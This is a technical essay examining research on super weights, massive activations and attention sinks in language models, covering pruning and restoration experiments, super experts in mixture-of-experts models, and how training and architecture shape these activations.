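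A simpler explanation is that the pruned model has lost much of its ability to use context. A model that can't use the preceding text does best by predicting words according to how common they are, and stopwords are the most common. The original model confidently predicted "cold" after "Summer is hot. Winter is", which requires using the first sentence. The pruned model weakly favored "the", as one would expect if it were predicting without context.

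The averages over 500 prompts can't distinguish this from a specific effect on stopwords. A word like "cold" is the correct next word for very few prompts, so its average probability is low even in an undamaged model, and the average hides most of the damage. Non-stopwords became 2 to 3 times less probable on average, but on WikiText-2 the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 214.

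Other models don't fall back on the same words. Wesel found that removing the super weights from Qwen3-MoE made the end-of-message marker more likely, with a reported increase of 16%. *Superweight damage repair in OLMo-1B utilizing a single row* describes a pruned model that completed "The capital of Canada is" with "a lot of people" and then repeated "of". The model also produced many words related to the sea, so the researcher suggested that the weight belonged to a "water neuron". This suggestion rests on a few prompts, but sea-related words are too uncommon for loss of context alone to explain them. So suppressing stopwords doesn't seem to be a general function of super weights.

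Yu and colleagues illustrate the super activation travelling along the residual stream and suppressing stopwords at the end. But the residual stream carries a value from layer to layer only at its own token, so the super activation at the first token can influence predictions at later tokens only through attention.

The weight's small contribution at each later token has a more direct path. It can stay in that token's residual stream until the end and shift the scores of the possible next words. If the blocks in between don't react to it, pruning changes the score of word v at token i by about

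Δzᵥ = −Uᵥⱼ γⱼ δᵢ / rᵢ

where U is the final matrix, γⱼ is the learned scale factor for channel j in the last normalisation, and rᵢ is the root mean square of the token's final vector. If δᵢ were similar at all ordinary tokens, pruning would make the same words more likely everywhere, whatever the text. That would be a genuine second function.

But the effect is probably too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that δᵢ = 1, γⱼ = 1 and rᵢ = 2, and that the entries in U for the comma and for "cold" differ by 0.05. The gap between their scores then changes by 0.025, and their relative odds by about 2.5%. A tenfold change in the odds would require the gap to change by about 2.3, roughly 90 times as much. The actual entries are in the published model files, so it would be easy to check whether column 3968 of the final matrix favours stopwords at all.

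Yu and colleagues did not publish stopword probabilities for the restored model, but Lambada is an indirect test because it asks for the last word of a passage, which is rarely a stopword. The pruned model almost never supplied the right word, while the restored model did so in about one passage in eight, so at least part of the problem depends on the activation. The rest could come from the loss of a separate function or from an incomplete restoration, and this result can't distinguish between the two.

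Attention sinks don't provide a simple explanation for the remaining damage either. Yu and colleagues report in their appendix that sinks persisted after they removed the super weights, even though the models' quality fell. The pruned models still attended to the usual token, but what they received from it may have changed. Wesel, by contrast, found that removing the super weights from Qwen3-MoE reduced attention to the first token.

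### What partial recovery can establish

The best argument for Yu and colleagues' conclusion is that their test needs very few assumptions. If they restored the first token correctly, it follows algebraically that the remaining damage came from other tokens. They defined the super activation as a single value, and restoring that value did not fully repair the model, so in that narrow sense the activation explains only part of the weight's effect.

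A further argument is based on normalisation. Suppose the first token had only one massive activation, with a value of 1,000, and its other coordinates had a combined length of 20. Cutting the large value to 250 would leave the normalised vector almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998. The smaller activation would therefore have little effect on later blocks, so the collapse would need another cause.

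This second argument fails if the token has another massive activation, as it does in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. The evidence that pruning shrinks the activation by 75% comes from a plot of the largest value in each layer's output. The remaining value might belong to a different channel, in which case the super activation itself shrank by at least 75%. If the super activation fell from 1,000 to zero while another channel stayed at 250, the cosine similarity between the token's vectors before and after pruning would be only about 0.24, and later blocks would receive a very different input.

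The main reply to Yu and colleagues is that damage at another token may come from the same mechanism. If a distorted activation at a full stop causes the remaining damage, the weight still acts by creating massive activations, and the experiment restored too few of them. If the restoration was faulty, we can learn little about the weight from the result.

Work on locating behaviour in models faces a related problem. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy selected weights from a specialised model into its base model and measure how much of the difference between the models this closes, using a ratio like the recovered fraction. They treat a large recovery as evidence that the copied weights are enough to produce much of the effect. They also warn that a part can seem important because it amplifies a signal that other weights created. A small recovery is harder to interpret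 because the restored part may matter little or may work only together with something still missing.

The reply seems more convincing than the original conclusion. The scaling results make ordinary tokens an unlikely source of most of the lost accuracy, and no published evidence rules out that the restoration missed some tokens or was faulty. The activation may still explain only part of the effect, but one experiment that doesn't report which token positions it restored is not enough to establish a second mechanism.

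Restoring channel 3968 at progressively more tokens would separate the explanations:

| Source of the remaining damage | Only the first token restored | All tokens with massive activations restored | All tokens restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed full stops or similar tokens | Partial recovery | Nearly complete recovery | Complete recovery |
| Small changes at ordinary tokens | Partial recovery | Partial recovery | Complete recovery |
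| Wrong sign or wrong layer | Partial recovery or none | Partial recovery or none | Incomplete until someone fixes the code |
| Error in the published table | Scores differ from the published ones | Depends on the true cause | Complete recovery |

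## Models in which the weight and the activation come apart

Llama-7B, the model in the restoration experiment, has a single listed super weight, which feeds the channel of its super activation. Many other models don't fit this pattern. Some have massive activations but no known essential weight, and in others several weights contribute to the activation. Whether every massive activation has a super weight behind it is two questions: whether one weight supplies most of the activation, and whether the model collapses without that weight. A model could still work without the weight that supplies most of its massive activation.

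### Choosing weights by activation spikes or by size

Subramanian and colleagues pruned weights in ten models. For five of them, they used coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, who search for activation spikes. They had no coordinates for the other five, so they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down projections. Random guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Easy and 50% on WinoGrande.

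| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Coordinates | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | Coordinates | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Coordinates | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Coordinates | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
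| Llama-3-8B | Coordinates | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% | 73.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Size | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% | 69.4% → 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Size | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% | 60.9% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% | 62.7% → 63.0% |
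| Gemma-2-9B-it | Size | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% | 75.9% → 76.0% |

The first five rows confirm that a handful of weights can be essential. They are weaker evidence about single weights, because only the Mistral test removed just one. In OLMo-1B, losing one of the two weights is enough to break the model, since pruning it alone raised perplexity to 2,884 in the retraining experiment. The table doesn't show whether losing any single weight would break Phi-3-mini or Llama-3-8B. OLMo-7B collapsed after losing only two of its four listed weights.

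The last five rows show that super weights can't be identified by their size. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B performs equally well without them. The product formula predicts this, since a large weight has very little effect when its neuron's activation is small.

For the same reason, these rows don't show that the five models lack super weights. Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from each model, chosen by size, which was already known to be a poor guide. They concede that the spike search may find critical positions that ranking by size misses, but they conclude that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models. To support that conclusion, they would need to run the spike search on the five models and prune the weights it finds.

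Su, Li and colleagues (2025) did roughly that for one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They searched the model for spikes and found four weights in layer 1 (counting from zero), all attached to neuron 1417 and feeding channels 400, 698, 1159 and 2029. With those weights pruned, the model responded to a request to solve 3x + 7 = 25 by repeating fragments such as "ssel" and "Quy". After random pruning, it still solved the equation.

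This is one sample answer, without a perplexity score. It's also slightly unclear whether they removed only the weights, as the text describes, or whole neurons, as the label on the results suggests. Zeroing a whole neuron would also remove its contributions to the model's other 2,044 channels. Either way, Llama-3.2-1B depends on something that can't be found by looking at the two largest weights.

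Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations ruined Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but did little harm to Gemma-2-9B. This suggests that if any of the five models truly lacks a super weight, it is most likely Gemma-2-9B. However, Owen and colleagues tested the base model, while Subramanian and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned one.

Spikes are also an imperfect guide to super weights. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the down projections. Nine weights, spread over layers 1 to 12 of the 16-layer model, did so in every sample. The directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1, so at least seven weights reliably produce spikes without being known super weights. They did not report what happens when these weights are removed. Some may produce the largest spike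 in their layer only because no spike there is very large.

### The source of the Llama-3-8B coordinates

Subramanian and colleagues attribute all the coordinates in the first group to Yu and colleagues, but the directory in the second version of Yu and colleagues' paper doesn't include Llama-3-8B or any other Llama 3 model. The three coordinates for Llama-3-8B may come from another version of the paper, from its released code, or from a search by Subramanian and colleagues. So the replication covers four models from that directory and one whose coordinates have no clear source.

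The Llama-3-8B result still counts as evidence, because zeroing three arbitrary weights out of eight billion would not reduce ARC-Easy accuracy to chance. Li clamped three massive-activation channels in this model, which would explain the number of weights if a single neuron feeds all three channels through one large weight each.

### Several weights on one neuron

Su and colleagues' list is also relevant to channel 1415 of LLaMA2-7B, which has massive activations but no listed super weight. If neuron 7890 feeds both channel 1415 and channel 2533, the weight at [1415, 7890] should be large.

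Su and colleagues report this pair in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and is built on a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, and in Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The missing weight is therefore very likely present in LLaMA2-7B too.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes neuron 7890 similarly and calls it a super neuron. It activates strongly on the first token and hardly at all on the rest of the sequence. Its large outgoing weights connect to only a few channels, including 2533.

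It is still unknown whether the weight at [1415, 7890] is itself a super weight. Su and colleagues pruned both weights together, and LLaVA then answered a question about a baseball player's number with repeated syllables. Pruning only one of the two might have been enough to cause this failure.

Putting the published coordinates side by side shows how differently models arrange these weights:

| Model | Listed weights | Neurons | Channels | Layers |
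|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Phi-3-mini combines both kinds of sharing, since neurons 808 and 2723 each feed the same three channels. The six weights depend on only two neurons firing, so the arrangement is less distributed than it would be if each weight had its own neuron.

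This kind of sharing makes it hard to say how important any one weight is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neuron 808 adds (600, 300, −300) to the three channels at the first token and neuron 2723 adds (400, 200, −200), for a total of (1000, 500, −500). Pruning only the weight from neuron 808 to the first channel leaves (400, 500, −500), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the original total. Pruning all three of neuron 808's weights leaves (400, 200, −200), which is smaller than the original but points in the same direction.

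Later blocks receive a normalised copy, so in this example removing three weights would disturb them less than removing one. The example assumes that both neurons feed the channels in the same proportions and that losing the first doesn't affect the second. These assumptions may not hold in the real model, but the example shows why the damage from pruning six weights together can't be divided among them. Separating their effects would require pruning the weights one at a time, grouped by neuron, and grouped by channel.

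### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in place of one. A small component called the router scores them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer adds

Σₑ Gₑ · FFNₑ(n)

to the token's vector, where n is the normalised vector, Gₑ is the router's score for expert e, and the sum covers only the selected experts. This lets a model have a very large number of weights while using a small share of them for each token.

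A weight in one of these experts therefore adds Gₑ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ to channel j at token i, or nothing if the router does not send the token to that expert. So a massive activation requires a high router score as well as a large neuron value and a large weight.

Su and colleagues asked which experts produce massive activations. They call an expert a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and the largest value in its down projection's output is both in the top 0.5% among all experts and more than a tenth of the overall maximum. Unlike a super weight, a super expert is defined by the activation it produces, so meeting the definition doesn't show that the model needs it.

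Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, of which three, in layers 1, 2 and 3, are super experts. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, and the next expert's is 63.5. The massive activation builds up over the three layers. When Su and colleagues skipped one of these experts, its contribution disappeared, and when they skipped all three, the massive activations disappeared.

The table shows the effect on quality. Mean accuracy covers nine tests, one of which, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems.

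| Model | Super experts | WikiText-2 perplexity | Mean accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% |

When Su and colleagues skipped the same number of random experts, mean accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points, even when the experts came from the same layers. Experts with extreme outputs in the final layer were also dispensable, since skipping three of them in Qwen3-30B-A3B left perplexity at 8.71. An extreme output therefore matters only in the layers where it can start a massive activation.

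Perplexity, though, rose far less in these models than in dense ones, which have a single feed-forward block per layer. Removing an entire expert raised log perplexity by 1.93 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by about 0.5 in the other two, whereas removing a single weight from Llama-7B raised it by 5.36.

Removing super experts did much more damage to long answers. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, has ten super experts. Without them, its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. The model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Perplexity is measured on existing text, so each prediction starts from a sound passage, whereas in a long answer the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

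Skipping an expert also removes whatever else it does for other tokens, so the damage may not all come from the lost activation. Su and colleagues narrow this down for Qwen3-30B-A3B by listing one weight in each of the three super experts, attached to neurons 711, 59 and 423, all feeding channel 940. Without these weights, the model began solving 3x + 7 = 25 sensibly and then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" indefinitely. The same doubt about weights and whole neurons applies here.

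This arrangement would suit a restoration experiment better than Llama-7B does. The router gives the first token very high scores for the super experts and spreads other tokens more evenly, so pruning a weight inside one of these experts leaves many ordinary tokens untouched in that layer. If most of the damage remained after restoring channel 940's original value at the first token after each of the three layers, it would have to come from the smaller number of other tokens that pass through those experts.

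### Candidate weights that do no harm

Wesel looked for super weights in four mixture-of-experts models and published the results on the blog of Ceramic, an AI company. Wesel adapted Yu and colleagues' code to record each expert separately. All four models had activation spikes and yielded candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. Its three candidates were in the same experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

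Some of the other candidates were probably false alarms. Yu and colleagues say that one prompt is enough for the search, but Wesel found spikes that appeared with their demonstration prompt and disappeared when averaged over 100 prompts on varied subjects. Such spikes are more likely in a mixture-of-experts model, where a different prompt can send tokens to different experts.

Other spikes were real, but no single weight caused them. After removing the first candidates, Wesel found no more, but spikes remained at either the input or the output of a down projection, never both. Wesel suspects their source lies outside the down projection.

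The arithmetic of the down projection could explain this more simply. Many moderate products can add up to an output spike without any input spike. An input spike can also produce no output spike if the neuron's outgoing weights are all small. Wesel's search required values above 50 in both the input and the output, so it would miss an output of 1,000 summed from forty neurons with values below 50.

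The finding that three models survived also depends on how survival was tested. Wesel tested them with sample text and 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity suggests that a model can do fairly well on short predictions and still fail completely at long reasoning. The three models may therefore have weights whose removal causes serious damage that these tests don't measure.

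Wesel also disagrees with Su and colleagues about what the weights do. Su and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, on Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely tied to the super weights' neuron responded to the marker that ends a text. They infer that super experts help a model recognise where to stop, which would explain the endless repetition. But when Wesel removed the super weights from Qwen3-MoE at normal sampling settings, the model often stopped immediately. A general role in ending text doesn't fit both the repetition and the early stopping. Models also tend to place massive activations on special markers, which could explain why the features responded there.

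### One mechanism spread out, or a different one

Suppose two models each have a massive activation of 1,000. In the first, a single product of a weight and its input contributes 750 of it. In the second, the activation is the sum of fifty such products of 20 each. Pruning the most important weight removes 75% of the activation in the first model and 2% in the second. The second model has no super weight for this activation, but its later layers receive the same vector and can use it in the same way.

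Models may differ more in how the activation forms. In Phi-3-mini, OLMo-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a few neurons add large values to the same channels, and the models fail when researchers remove the weights together. All three seem to use the same mechanism, spread across several neurons, although no one has confirmed that the neurons in different layers respond to a common trigger direction. It is not unusual for massive activations to form in several stages; Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also saw this in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B.

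Shangwen Sun and colleagues showed that a massive activation can also form without a down projection. They trained several versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion weights, changing only the feed-forward block. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, as in Llama | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
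| Two layers, no gate | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69.3% |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 688 | 58.9% |
| None, with extra attention blocks instead | 10.8 | 637 | 73.9% |

The last model lacks the type of matrix that contains the super weights in the directory, so it can't have a super weight of that kind, but its largest activation is still 637. Sun and colleagues found that the two blocks with an internal nonlinearity can create a spike in one step, while the linear and attention-only versions build it up over many layers. They did not prune single weights in these models, so one weight in an attention block might still be critical.

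Not every massive activation comes from a down-projection super weight. Some accumulate gradually in attention blocks, even if later layers treat them the same way. In some pretrained models with gradual accumulation, such as OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, zeroing the massive activations does almost no harm. These models may have no critical weight because their massive activations may not be critical.

### Do super weights affect attention sinks?

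Yu and colleagues expected a connection between super weights and sinks, but they report that sinks persisted without the super weights. They give no figures for this and don't name the models. Wesel takes them to claim that super weights are unrelated to sinks, which is a stronger claim than they make.

Su and colleagues measured the effect of removing super experts with a decay rate:

D = 1 − (1/H) · Σₕ (s′ₕ / sₕ)

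Here H is the number of heads, sₕ is the share of its attention that head h gives the sink token before pruning, and s′ₕ is the share after pruning. The rate is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the sinks vanish. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it was around 0.9 or higher across the layers, so a head that had given the first token 80% of its attention would typically give it 8% or less. Wesel also saw attention to the first token fall in Qwen3-MoE after removing only the weights.

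These results don't necessarily conflict, because the interventions differ in strength. Skipping the super experts eliminates the massive activations, whereas pruning Llama-7B's super weight leaves a quarter of the activation. If the first token has no other massive activation, normalisation would cancel most of that reduction, and the key that later tokens attend to would barely change. The experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues fits this pattern. When they removed a whole block's contribution to the first token of Llama-3-8B, the sinks disappeared.

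Shi and colleagues describe attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations, partly because the sinks always appeared in later layers than the activations. Li's clamping test on GPT-2 showed that this order is weak evidence of causation.

Most likely, a super weight affects sinks only through the massive activation, and only in models whose sinks depend on that activation. The change in attention would then depend on how much of the activation remains after pruning. Computing the decay rate of Llama-7B's sinks would test this, because sinks that "persisted" could have kept 95% of their attention or only half. If the decay rate is close to zero, Llama-7B collapses with its sinks almost intact, so losing them can't be the cause.

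## How the weight and the activation arise in training

In a trained model, a massive activation comes largely from multiplying a large weight by a large neuron value. If one training process produces both the super weight and the massive activation, they should appear together, and a change that prevents the activation should also prevent the super weight. Researchers have observed massive activations forming during training and have trained models that largely lack them, but nobody appears to have done the same for super weights.

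At each training step, the model predicts a batch of text, and an optimiser changes every weight slightly to reduce the prediction loss. The optimiser uses gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each number in the model changes. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

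### From many large channels to a few

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tracks massive activations through training. The researchers trained models of 51, 203 and 380 million weights, saving a copy, or checkpoint, every 500 steps. They also examined Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with about 150 public checkpoints each. Activations in small models often fall below the usual thresholds for a massive activation, so the researchers measured the largest value at the sink token instead. In one layer of the 51-million-weight model, this value reached about 400 times the median.

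Chance largely determines which channel holds this value. In the 51-million-weight model, the largest value moved from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000 of 40,000. In a second run with a different random seed, it settled in channel 263. Three runs of Pythia-410m had no channel in common among their top three. In the main Pythia-410m run, the final top three channels were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

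This strengthens the case that Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which have the same special neuron and channel, share some training history.

Yu and colleagues found that super weights stay in place after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the same kinds of token in both LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. Moving the activation to another channel would require matching changes in every later layer that uses it, and brief further training puts little pressure on the model to change in this way.

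After the leading channels settle, the others shrink. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410m's training, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The gap between the leading channels and the rest kept widening until the end of training, long after the ratio of the largest value to the median had levelled off. The study found no measurement that explains why some large channels stay large while others collapse.

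The surviving channels partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of the three at every depth lowered average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, while zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08. In Li's test on Pythia-410m, clamping three channels instead raised attention to the first token. The model may depend on these channels differently by the end of training, but the disagreement could also come from the choice of text, since the first test used a single text of 256 tokens and Li's used very few texts.

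### Weight decay limits the growth

Weight decay held growth back in the study's experiments, although the study's subtitle refers to "weight-decay-driven growth". The researchers took a checkpoint near the peak of the 51-million-weight model and continued training for 8,000 steps with and without decay. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) and by 18% when the learning rate also fell. At the constant learning rate, the massive activation itself levelled off rather than fell, so this test is mainly about the overall scale of the activations.

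A second experiment measured the massive activation directly, using decay coefficients λ from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay brought an earlier and lower peak. The researchers explain this as a balance. Let G be the fractional rate at which AdamW's updates enlarge the weights that feed the channel. Those weights grow while G is greater than λ and stop when the two are equal. If G falls with the square of the activation's size m, then

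G = c / m², so m_peak = √(c / λ)

where c is a constant. Quadrupling the decay should therefore halve the peak, which is close to what they measured. However, they chose the square in this formula to fit the same measurements, so the match is not independent evidence for the balance.

In the 7-billion-parameter model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained, turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. It also made perplexity slightly worse and attention sinks less common. With weight decay on, doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens cut the largest activation by about half, from 3,818 to 1,848, and improved perplexity.

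### Whole rows, not single weights

The Life Cycle study also tracks the weights that produce the activation. For each channel, it groups the matching rows of the down projection and the attention block's output matrix from all layers, and calls them the channel's writer rows. In Pythia-410m, each channel's writer rows contain more than 100,000 weights. The study reports their combined length and the forces on them, but not the value of any individual weight.

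A super weight could grow without noticeably changing the combined length of a channel's writer rows. In the 51-million-weight model, that length was 11.5 for the leading channel late in training. Adding one weight of magnitude 2, about the size of Llama-7B's super weight, would increase it by only 1.5%.

The bulk measure still shows that the weights can grow while the activation shrinks. The length of the activation's writer rows rose from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, which implies that the activation shrank by about a fifth. Each contribution to a channel is a weight times its input, so the inputs must have become smaller or less well matched to the weights. If super weights behave the same way, neither the size of the weight nor the size of the activation would be a reliable measure of the other.

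The researchers also set a channel's writer rows to zero partway through training, then trained for another 200 to 300 steps. Training rebuilt the massive activation. When they doubled the rows instead, training removed 73% of the excess. It removed almost as much, 71%, when they raised the 16 largest channels together by enough to lengthen the token's vector by the same amount. So training seems to regulate the length of the whole vector more than any particular channel.

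They infer that the sink would form again in different channels if these were suppressed, and they take the runs with different seeds as confirmation. Those runs show only that the initial choice of channels is random. In the rebuilding experiment, the activation came back in the same channel. Comparing the individual weights before and after would show whether one large weight came back with it or many smaller ones took over.

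### Gradients that gather at the first token

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) try to explain why training produces such large values when normalisation discards most of their size. They look for the answer in the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients from the output back to the input.

An attention head's output at token t is a sum of value vectors vₛ, weighted by attention shares aₜₛ. The gradient for a value vector is therefore a sum with the same weights:

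∇vₛ = Σ(t ≥ s) aₜₛ gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Suppose every token in a text of 2,048 gives half its attention to the first one. The first token's weights in this sum then add up to about 1,024, while those of the other tokens average 0.5. If the gradients gₜ point in similar directions, the first token receives a gradient about 2,000 times larger than a typical token's. If they point in many directions, much of this cancels.

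Chen and colleagues call the concentration of gradient at the first token a gradient sink. They measured it at the normalised input to attention, dividing the gradient at the first token by the average over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in released ones such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and a smaller part through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token can only attend to itself.

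The gradient then passes back through normalisation, where the length of the token's vector matters:

‖∇x‖ ≤ max|γ| · ‖∇y‖ / rms(x)

Here x is the vector before normalisation, y the vector after it, γ the learned scale factors, and rms(x) the length of x divided by √d. The same change alters the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so it has less effect on the normalised vector. The two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token give it an rms of about 48. A token with an rms of 0.5 would pass back roughly 95 times as much of the same gradient. On this account, less of the gradient that collects at a sink reaches the rest of the network because of the massive activation.

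If that is why massive activations form, weakening the gradients by another route should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which replaces each value vector with

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a scale that each head learns. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale weakens their gradients the most. In a model with 0.3 billion weights, the median gradient-sink ratio fell from about 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's vector became much shorter, but the attention sinks remained. The same happened in a model with 1 billion weights.

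V-scale also shortens the value vectors, which could have caused the change. As a control, the researchers trained a version that altered the gradients but not the forward computation. It had a similar effect, so changing the gradients is enough to suppress massive activations. The control is somewhat imprecise, because the altered gradients no longer point in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and they affect everything the model learns through its value vectors, not only the length of one token's vector.

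The inequality shows that a long vector weakens gradients, but it doesn't show that training lengthens the vector for this reason. Training reduces prediction loss, and nothing in it directly favours smaller gradients. Normalisation may provide the link, because its output doesn't depend on the vector's length. The gradient it passes back is therefore at right angles to the vector, and a step at right angles makes the vector longer. If a token's gradients were large, its vector would then lengthen quickly until its length damped them. This explanation is only plausible, because training adjusts weights that all tokens share, not the token's vector itself.

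The Life Cycle study supports the role of vector length. It removed large channels one at a time, and the gradient at the sink token rose roughly as the vector became shorter, whichever channel was removed. However, removing the largest channel shortened the vector by only about 5%, so the experiment tested a narrow range of lengths.

If sinks create the pressure for massive activations, fewer sinks should mean smaller activations. One result from Shangwen Sun and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this account. When they computed the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, but the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. The sink ratio doesn't measure how much gradient reaches the first token, though, and a few strong sinks over thousands of positions might still collect a lot of it. Measuring the gradient-sink ratio in that model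 would show whether they do.

### Training without massive activations

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also changed the architecture of their 7-billion-weight model, one part at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalise each block's output, but on the input side only queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
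| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Normalising a block's output limits how much it can add to the residual stream in one step. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one channel can't shrink the others. The three changes to normalisation made the activations much smaller, but sinks remained common. The gate, which depends on the current token, lets a head reduce its own output, and it removed most of the sinks as well.

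Only the value of 92 is clearly too small to count as massive. The value of 520 would still count if the median were about 0.5 or less. Longer training might also weaken the effect. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise each block's output, yet Owen and colleagues found massive activations in all the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models they tested. The version with the value of 92 follows the design of recent OLMo models, and OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations.

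Mingjie Sun and colleagues took a more direct approach. If massive activations let a model add a nearly constant term to its attention output, then a model that already has such a term shouldn't need them. They gave each attention head one extra key k′ and one extra value v′, which training adjusts but which belong to no token:

Attention = softmax( Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d ) [V; v′ᵀ]

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the text, and d sets the scale of the scores. The researchers trained three versions of a small GPT-2, and all three performed equally well. Massive activations formed in the standard version and in the one with an extra sink token at the start of each text. They did not form in the version with the extra keys and values, where the largest activations grew only gradually with depth.

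This result fits the idea that massive activations supply a bias, but it fits the gradient account equally well. When a head attends to v′, the gradients go directly to v′, not through a token's residual stream, so no token needs a long vector to weaken them. An extra sink token doesn't remove that need, because its vector goes through the same layers as any other token's. The experiment also used a type of model that may not depend much on massive activations, since Owen and colleagues zeroed them in GPT-2 with almost no effect.

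In a very small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) changed the residual connections instead. They trained models of about a million weights to find a planted item in a short sequence. In one pair, they replaced the running sum of the residual stream with a learned weighted average of earlier outputs. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 97.9 to 38.9. The share of attention on the first token rose from 0.183 to 0.202 at the training length of 96 tokens, but fell from 0.075 to 0.046 at 768 tokens.

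This is weak evidence that residual connections affect activations and sinks separately. Neither model learned the task, and the sink measurements varied widely between seeds. Neither activation reached 100. An average also can't exceed its largest input, so some reduction is likely whatever the model learns.

In the same pilot, Rizwan and colleagues trained an ordinary model with the loss computed either at every position or only at the final answer. Limiting the loss to the answer cut the share of attention on the first token from 0.316 to 0.049 and the largest activation from 74.9 to 26.2, while the model did equally well on the task. The gradient account could explain these drops, because far fewer gradients can collect at the first token when only one position is in the loss. But the model also has to produce useful output at far fewer positions, so it may have less use for a sink.

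### The missing test for super weights

These experiments show that models can predict text well without very large activations. None of the papers reports removing single weights from the altered models, and no one appears to have published such a test elsewhere. So we don't know whether removing a single weight could still badly damage a model trained without massive activations.

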